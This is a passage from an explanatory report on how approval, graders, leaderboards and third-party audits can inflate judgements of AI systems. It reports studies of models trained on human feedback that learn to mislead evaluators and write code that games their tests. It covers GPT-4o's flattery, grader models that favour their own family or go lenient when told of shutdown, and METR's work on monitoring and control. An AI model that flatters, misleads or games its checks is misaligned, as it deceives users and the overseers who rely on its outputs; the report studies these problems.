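| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
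|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder cases.

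These figures look much less reliable since Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. During training, the chatbot was given only about the first tenth of a typical story, which left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable, so training could make its answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. Wen's team replied that judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either, but those judges had other help.

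Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. The conflict also disappeared when they used the newer model with the cut stories, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, and about 30 per cent of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. The original experiment still illustrates what training can reward when nobody checks the facts, but its percentages are a poor guide to training in which the judge has the facts.

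Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has already happened in commercial products. They distinguish feedback from annotators, whom a developer can instruct to check an answer, from feedback from users, who mostly click on what they like.

### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

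OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to test the result. If users like flattery, a test that counts their approval won't expose it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

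Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went with the users' response over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

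This is OpenAI's own early assessment. It is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer about its product, but it can't show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs ratings, because it doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users then have more time to discover mistakes, but they will still miss many.

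### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Sycophancy is still common. In tests of 11 models summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the models protected users' self-image more than human advisers did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48 per cent of cases where researchers described a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models backed whichever side the user took.

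It is less clear that training on approval is the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. Across nine comparisons (three tests for each model), training on preferences increased sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one.

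Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learn to imitate example answers. On the test of social flattery, for instance, one model's score rose from 41 to 77 per cent during that stage, then fell to 74 per cent after preference training. Yang and colleagues therefore hold developers, who choose the examples, more responsible than the people who rate answers. The style of the examples can matter too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

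These findings fit the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can have an effect in either direction. They provide little evidence about GPT-4o, because none of the three models was trained on clicks from hundreds of millions of users.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that how strongly approval favours agreeable answers depends a good deal on who gives it. The study compared the answers people preferred in three datasets with the ones they passed over. In one, which used crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena's users and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values. Much of this preference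 was harmless, since the user was often right.

The collections differed more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The Arena voters were ordinary users choosing what they liked, so this result supports the distinction between users and annotators. But the collections also contained different questions and answers, which may explain part of the difference.

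Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training had ended. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. In 2025, OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

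## AI graders and leaderboards

Chatbots produce far more answers than people can read, so developers use other AI models, which researchers often call "LLM judges", to grade most of them. An AI grader is not paid, but people choose its training data and decide whether to use or buy it, and their wish for favourable verdicts can affect the results.

### What a grader does

A program sends the grader a question, one or two answers and instructions, and the grader returns a verdict. The instructions may be to pick the better of two answers, to score a single answer, or to work through a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Suppose a user writes that her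 father has chest pain and a numb arm. One criterion might add ten points if the chatbot tells her to call an ambulance, and another might deduct five if it recommends a drug. The grader answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

Developers use graders to score benchmarks, vendors can use them to check annotators' work, and training programs can use the graders' scores as rewards. A wrong verdict may mislead a benchmark's readers or cost an annotator her fee. In training, the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader wrongly passes.

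### How acceptance reaches a grader

Many graders are trained on labels from people. If annotators guessed what the client wanted because a rejected task would have paid nothing, the grader learns to reproduce their guesses. If they labelled garbled questions as though nothing was wrong, the grader gets no examples of anyone objecting. How much this matters is unknown, because none of the experiments described below compares graders trained on labels bought under different contracts.

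A client that prefers favourable verdicts can choose a lenient AI grader, as it might choose a lenient human evaluator, even if the grader has nothing to gain from leniency.

A vendor that sells a grader also needs its clients to renew, and fixing the errors they complain about can make the grader more lenient without anyone intending it. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good. It fails 20 good answers and passes 20 bad ones, so it reports the correct total of 900. The client checks only the failed answers, finds the 20 mistakes and complains, and the vendor fixes them. The grader now makes 20 errors instead of 40, but its total has risen to 920, which is 20 too high.

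### Choosing a grader after seeing the scores

Evaluator shopping costs almost nothing when the evaluator is a model. Suppose a developer must show that 95 per cent of 1,000 answers are safe, and grading an answer costs one cent. Testing three graders with four versions of the instructions makes 12 set-ups and costs $120, whereas the human firm in the earlier example charged $50,000 for a single verdict. If each set-up has a 15 per cent chance of wrongly passing the system, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 86 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because set-ups that share a grader will often make the same mistakes.

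Moving the pass mark for answers takes even less work, because the developer already has the scores. Suppose the grader rates the safety of 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, giving 880 of them a 4 or 5 and another 80 a 3. The system scores 88 per cent and fails if only 4s and 5s count as safe, but it scores 96 per cent and passes if 3s count too.

Developers sometimes have good reason to change a grader, for instance when it keeps marking correct answers wrong. They could justify the change by testing both graders on answers that people have already judged. Few researchers check even one grader against human judgement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 8 per cent of language-processing studies that used an AI grader explicitly made this comparison.

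Readers can seldom tell whether a developer chose an evaluation because it gave a favourable score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the comparisons. Ordinary differences in test settings could explain many of these gaps, but most reports left out settings that a reader would need to check this.

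### How far verdicts depend on the grader

Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten recent models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort to make 60 graders. Each grader used the official answers to judge whether a model had correctly answered 600 difficult exam questions. The graders were correct 96.5 per cent of the time on average. This figure may be slightly too high, because when at least 90 per cent of the graders agreed, the researchers treated the majority's verdict as correct.

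The graders differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a grader's errors that were wrongful passes. Switching models changed this share by up to 56 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 29. Suppose two graders are each wrong about 3.5 per cent of answers, but wrongful passes make up 78 per cent of the lenient one's errors and 22 per cent of the strict one's. The lenient grader will give a score about 2 points too high, and the strict one a score about 2 points too low. A developer could therefore gain about 4 points by choosing the lenient grader, even though both are equally accurate.

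The grader can also affect which model ranks higher. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI grader to compare chatbots, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a Gemini grader and graders from Anthropic's Sonnet line disagreed about the order of 18 to 29 per cent of model pairs. Incomplete answers affected this result, and graders agreed much more closely on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

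Changing the grader sometimes affects models' scores more than their ranking. For *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, researchers replaced a small OpenAI grader with a larger one. Most models' scores on answerable questions fell, but the main ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.91. As with credit ratings, a stable ranking is little help to a regulator that uses a fixed pass mark, because a model could fail under one grader and pass under the other.

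### Favouring a grader's own family

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven placed it, and all eight models showed the effect. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the gap slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

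A model can favour its own answers without anything like loyalty, because it can repeat the same error when it grades. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give that dose in its answer and then mark the answer correct. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer code, where a program could check whether each test had passed. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. Such mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was right in 97 per cent of its verdicts on code, but they are troublesome because whatever caused the bug may also have kept the grader from catching it.

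Not every model favours its own answers. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a panel's majority verdict in place of a known truth. By that measure, Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, and the largest distortion was about 10 points.

Graders can also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of downloadable models and never asked a model to grade its own answers. A family's models received 6.7 percentage points more support from a grader in that family than from the other graders. Comparing each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others would have confused favouritism with quality. That simpler calculation made Qwen, the strongest family, look biased by 16 points and Yi, the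 weakest, look neutral. When the study compared different graders' verdicts on the same family, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from a grader in their own family.

Familiar wording may account for part of the effect. Text from a grader's own model family was about twice as predictable to it as other text, and allowing for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61 per cent.

A developer that grades its products with its own model may therefore get a higher score without trying to. Panels of graders from several companies reduce the problem, though Pombal and colleagues found that they don't remove it. Awuni and colleagues also found that moving away from an equal mix of model families in the panel changed the result of 18.5 per cent of comparisons between two models.

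### Telling a grader what its verdict will cause

If AI graders have learned people's reluctance to deliver bad news, telling them the consequences of their scores might change their verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three downloadable models judge 1,520 answers. They ran each test once with neutral instructions and three more times with an added warning. One warning said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and the third that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

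The largest reported change was in one model's verdicts on borderline harmful answers. The model marked 33.1 per cent of them unsafe under the neutral instructions and 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to wide release. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so someone reading the reasoning would probably have missed the change.

The overall effect is less certain. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points in unsafe verdicts across two safety benchmarks, but the averages of their detailed results range from 0.3 to 2.6 points. They also didn't test an equally prominent sentence that mentioned no consequences. Any extra context might have had a similar effect, especially since the prospect of wide release should have made a careful grader stricter. The experiment is a reason to keep information about consequences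 out of a grader's instructions, but it is weak evidence that graders protect the models they judge.

Claims about what other people think can also sway some graders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Several chose the worse answer when told that most people preferred it. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased, and they were hardly affected by the order of the answers, which is well known to have swayed earlier graders. But they cost 37 times as much, so a developer with millions of answers to grade may still choose the more biased decision models.

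### Private tests on Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, receives two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. Developers can enter unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately and decide which version to release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the company released Llama 4 in 2025. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on Arena's leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

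Choosing the best of several versions can raise a score either by luck, since votes are noisy, or because voters really prefer that version. To test both on the live site, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, then two different versions of a larger one. The table converts the resulting score gaps, and the disputed estimates, into the share of votes the higher-scoring model would be expected to win against the other.

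| Source of the gap | Gap in score | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate for luck, after 50 private tests | 11 | 51.6% |
| Two identical copies | 17 | 52.4% |
| Two versions of a larger model | 38 | 55.4% |
| Simulation, best of 20 versions | about 50 | 57% |
| Simulation, best of 10 versions | about 100 | 64% |

The simulated figures, from different parts of the same paper, contradict each other because testing more versions should raise the best score further. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. Both objections are fair, so the 100-point gain mentioned earlier is an illustration rather than a measurement. Small gaps can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, where four other models ranked between the identical copies and nine between the two different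 versions.

Arena also says that any gain from luck disappears as new votes arrive. A gain from a version that voters prefer would last, and Arena thinks it is good that its site helps developers find their best model. That is true if votes measure quality. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters leaned towards agreeable answers even when the user was wrong, so the winning version may sometimes be the most flattering one.

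The two sides also disagree about access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions of a model. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test many versions. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena is defending its own policy and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

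Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. The released model's score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses scores that were high by luck. But developers receive the results of private tests confidentially, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the scores of rejected versions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a released model was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

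### When developers pay for the benchmark

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. It began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 its sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so Arena needs them to keep ordering. When it launched the service, the company, then called LMArena, promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

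Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Arena described itself as the neutral third party the world needs, and it has started to rank models on alignment, including whether they falsely claim to have finished a task. The valuation therefore gives it more reason to keep large developers happy as its rankings begin to cover safety. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that a payment has changed a score. Visitors cast the votes on the main leaderboard, and Arena publishes its ranking method and some of its data, but its staff still decide how often each model appears and when to retire it.

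Scale AI, the data vendor, also runs leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses them as an example of private evaluation, in which the organiser hides some or all of the test. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but outsiders can't check the results. Scale also has a financial interest in pleasing some of the companies whose models such leaderboards compare, because it has sold them training data.

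OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. The funding came with access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, at about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had kept some back for its own tests. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI's score was inflated. But even without training on the problems, a developer can use them to choose between versions of its model, and outsiders could not allow for this while the funding was secret.

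The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, disclosed its funding more openly. It announced that five AI developers were sponsoring its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and said that donations do not affect scores. It tests models on hidden questions and has recruited a panel of outside academics to audit its procedures. The panel could catch a score that staff had altered for a donor, but it would have more trouble detecting subtler influence, such as a preference for the kinds of puzzle that donors' models handle well.

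Researchers could look for that influence by checking whether donors' models score better on the sponsored benchmark than their results elsewhere would predict. Baghai and Becker used a similar approach to study Indian credit ratings. With only five donors, researchers could detect only a large bias.

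## Third-party audits of AI developers

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released chatbot, but only the developer can show an auditor how it guards an unreleased model or why it judged one safe enough to launch. An auditor of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, therefore needs the company's cooperation to see its records, even if someone else pays for the audit.

### How developers arrange outside assessments

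The developer usually invites an evaluator, negotiates a contract for that one job and decides what the evaluator may see. Brundage and colleagues write that standards for these arrangements are only beginning to form.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets, questions the company and publishes its opinion of the argument. For its March review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

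Both the developer's report and the review of it can change during the review process. During the first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review. Such exchanges correct misunderstandings, but they also give a developer a chance to persuade the reviewer privately to drop a criticism. When METR changed a later review, it published the original alongside the update, with an appendix describing the differences (METR, 2026).

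Other assessments test systems directly. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also lists two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether agents inside the companies might escape control.

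In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

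Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

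Even a fully independent auditor at the lower levels can give a wrongful pass, because she cannot flag what the developer has not shown her. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

### Who funds METR, and what it could lose

METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer that dislikes one of its reports has no fee to withhold. METR says its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with some support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

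METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell use of their models, and calls the amount significant. It could buy tokens instead, at least for models on public sale, but it could not buy Anthropic's unredacted risk report or permission to test a model before its release. The future-business term V in the flagging threshold is therefore smaller for METR than for a paid firm, but not zero.

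Suppose two evaluators each work with three developers, and one of the developers stops cooperating after a harsh report. An evaluator that earns a third of its income from each developer has to lay off staff. One funded by grants keeps its budget but can no longer study one of the three developers it was set up to study. Its donors might admire the report and give more, or decide that an evaluator without access is no longer worth funding.

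Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with others. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms. This resembles the Indian rating agencies that sold consulting to companies they rated, although Anthropic is a tiny client for a firm as large as Accenture.

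An auditor that refuses developers' money can still have other ties to them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

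Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports a month after Gyges wrote, which weakens the last objection a little, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement. The point about friendship is harder to answer, because the auditors and forensic experts in the experiments showed bias although their pay did not depend on their verdict. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, but disclosing a friendship only alerts readers to it and doesn't make the evaluator less friendly.

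### METR's criticism of Anthropic

Several of METR's reviews of Anthropic were critical, which suggests that dependence on access has not silenced it. In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

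In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report.

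Because the work began before the October terms, Anthropic had the right to block this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but says it changed none of its conclusions. The review was also fairly light, since it was based only on the company's internal risk report.

METR had much more access for its next two publications, both dated 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the August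 report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company moved closer to METR's view but did not concede that the August report was wrong. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's own forecasts could have led it to the same one.

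| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over the text | Redactions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on misalignment, 20 October | Could block it or redact any part | None | Risk probably low, but the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment |
| Review on automated research, 5 November | Could redact non-public information | METR described those that mattered to its conclusions | Risk low, but models may have crossed the early warning threshold |
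| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress about twice as fast as before |

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted some material to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since competitors would want a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

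Readers of the assessment know what METR concluded but cannot check most of the best evidence for it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine it. When a conclusion depends so much on judgement, readers have to rely on the evaluator's independence. The October review had less access and gave Anthropic more power over publication, yet it appeared without redactions, no doubt partly because it contained fewer secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how freely an evaluator can write.

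These reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access, criticise it in public and keep working with it, but they cannot show how often dependence softens a verdict. If METR had found ten serious weaknesses and played down five, readers would still have seen five criticisms and might have thought the review fearless. METR also agreed each time in October and November that the overall risk was low, the verdict that mattered most to Anthropic. That verdict may well be correct, but nobody has independent measurements to compare it with, like those the researchers in Gujarat had for chimney smoke.

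Anthropic is also an unusual client. It chose an evaluator known for criticism and had publicly promised to accept more scrutiny, so dropping METR after a bad review would have embarrassed the company. A developer that expected to react badly would probably never have invited METR. All the reviews also come from one grant-funded evaluator, so they are weak evidence of how a firm that needed Anthropic's fee would behave. A better test would be to give the same risk report to several evaluators, some paid by the developer and some not, and have each write its opinion before seeing the others'.

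### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from letting an AI system play a substantial part in choosing whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the system. In practice, the employer or the system's vendor hires and pays the auditor.

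The audit consists largely of arithmetic. If the software selects 40 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor makes similar calculations for racial and ethnic groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor never has to fail a system. This somewhat reduces the pressure on the auditor, but the employer may still prefer not to publish a low ratio, because a rejected candidate could cite it in a discrimination lawsuit.

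The city's rules exclude auditors who have helped to develop or use the software, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. These precautions are sensible, but few employers seem to have commissioned an audit at all. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

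The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Many may not use such software, and each employer decides for itself whether a program plays a large enough part in its decisions to need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company does not use such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law.

The city seldom used its power to investigate. The New York State Comptroller's office concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was ineffective. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach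 the right department.

An employer can be fined up to $1,500 for each day it uses unaudited software, which could add up to more than $500,000 over a year. But if we assume, purely for illustration, that an audit costs $20,000 and the chance of being fined is 1 per cent, the expected fine is only about $5,000. The employer would then save about $15,000 on average by skipping the audit, regardless of how independent the auditor would have been.

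An audit law would be easier to enforce on frontier developers than New York's law, because there are only a few of them, they are well known, and a missing audit would be obvious. Judging the quality of an audit would be much harder, because an opinion on whether a company can control its own models can't be checked with a few lines of arithmetic, as an impact ratio can. The New York studies also don't show how contingent fees affect audits, because they did not compare auditors on different kinds of contract.

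### Rules against fees that depend on the result

The simplest legal response to pay that depends on acceptance is to ban it when it is explicit. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, and it prohibits auditors' fees that depend on the result.

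The same article also bars auditors that, in the previous 12 months, sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit. Auditors must promise not to sell it such services for the following 12 months either. These rules address the kind of side business associated with inflated credit ratings in India. The platform still chooses its auditor, and can keep the same one for up to ten years in a row. That limit is much looser than Gujarat's three-year limit, which failed to keep pollution auditors honest.

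AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by evaluators for outside evaluations of AI systems, rules out pay that depends on the results. An evaluator can cite it when a client proposes such terms, but the client can still look for another evaluator that has not adopted it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply the same principle to AI developers. A "large frontier developer" would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The term covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, over three years, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit but could not "condition any payment, or the amount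 of any payment, on the results".

The bill would also limit what a developer could do with an unwelcome audit. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have to justify each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. A breach could cost up to $1 million a day.

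The bill's ban on contingent fees is not yet law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, several AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

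The bill might also replace some state rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers related to third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on contingent fees insufficient, because an auditor paid a fixed fee can still depend on the company it audits. If the company did not rehire the last firm that gave it a harsh verdict, the next auditor can notice this even if its contract doesn't mention the verdict.

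Brundage and colleagues recommend further protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. They also want urgent work on alternative ways to pay for audits, and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for high-assurance audits.

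That last rule fits the audits in which independence matters most. An outsider may be able to repeat the measurements from a narrow test of a single system, but in a high-assurance audit the auditor sees secrets that nobody else outside the company can examine, so relying parties have to take much more on trust. Changing who pays would not be enough if the developer still chose the auditor. A firm paid by a foundation would still want the developer to choose it again, because being chosen would bring in the foundation's money. In the Gujarat experiment, the plants neither chose their auditors nor paid them directly.

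### Licensed private verifiers

Some lawmakers want licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge both whether a developer has followed its own rules and whether it is safe enough. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it a "regulatory market", and to Dean Ball, who compares his proposed version, "private governance", to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

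Supporters argue that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. The government could set a goal and withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to meet it, rather than specify every test.

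Three legislatures have considered different versions.

| | What IVOs would do | What a developer would gain or owe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
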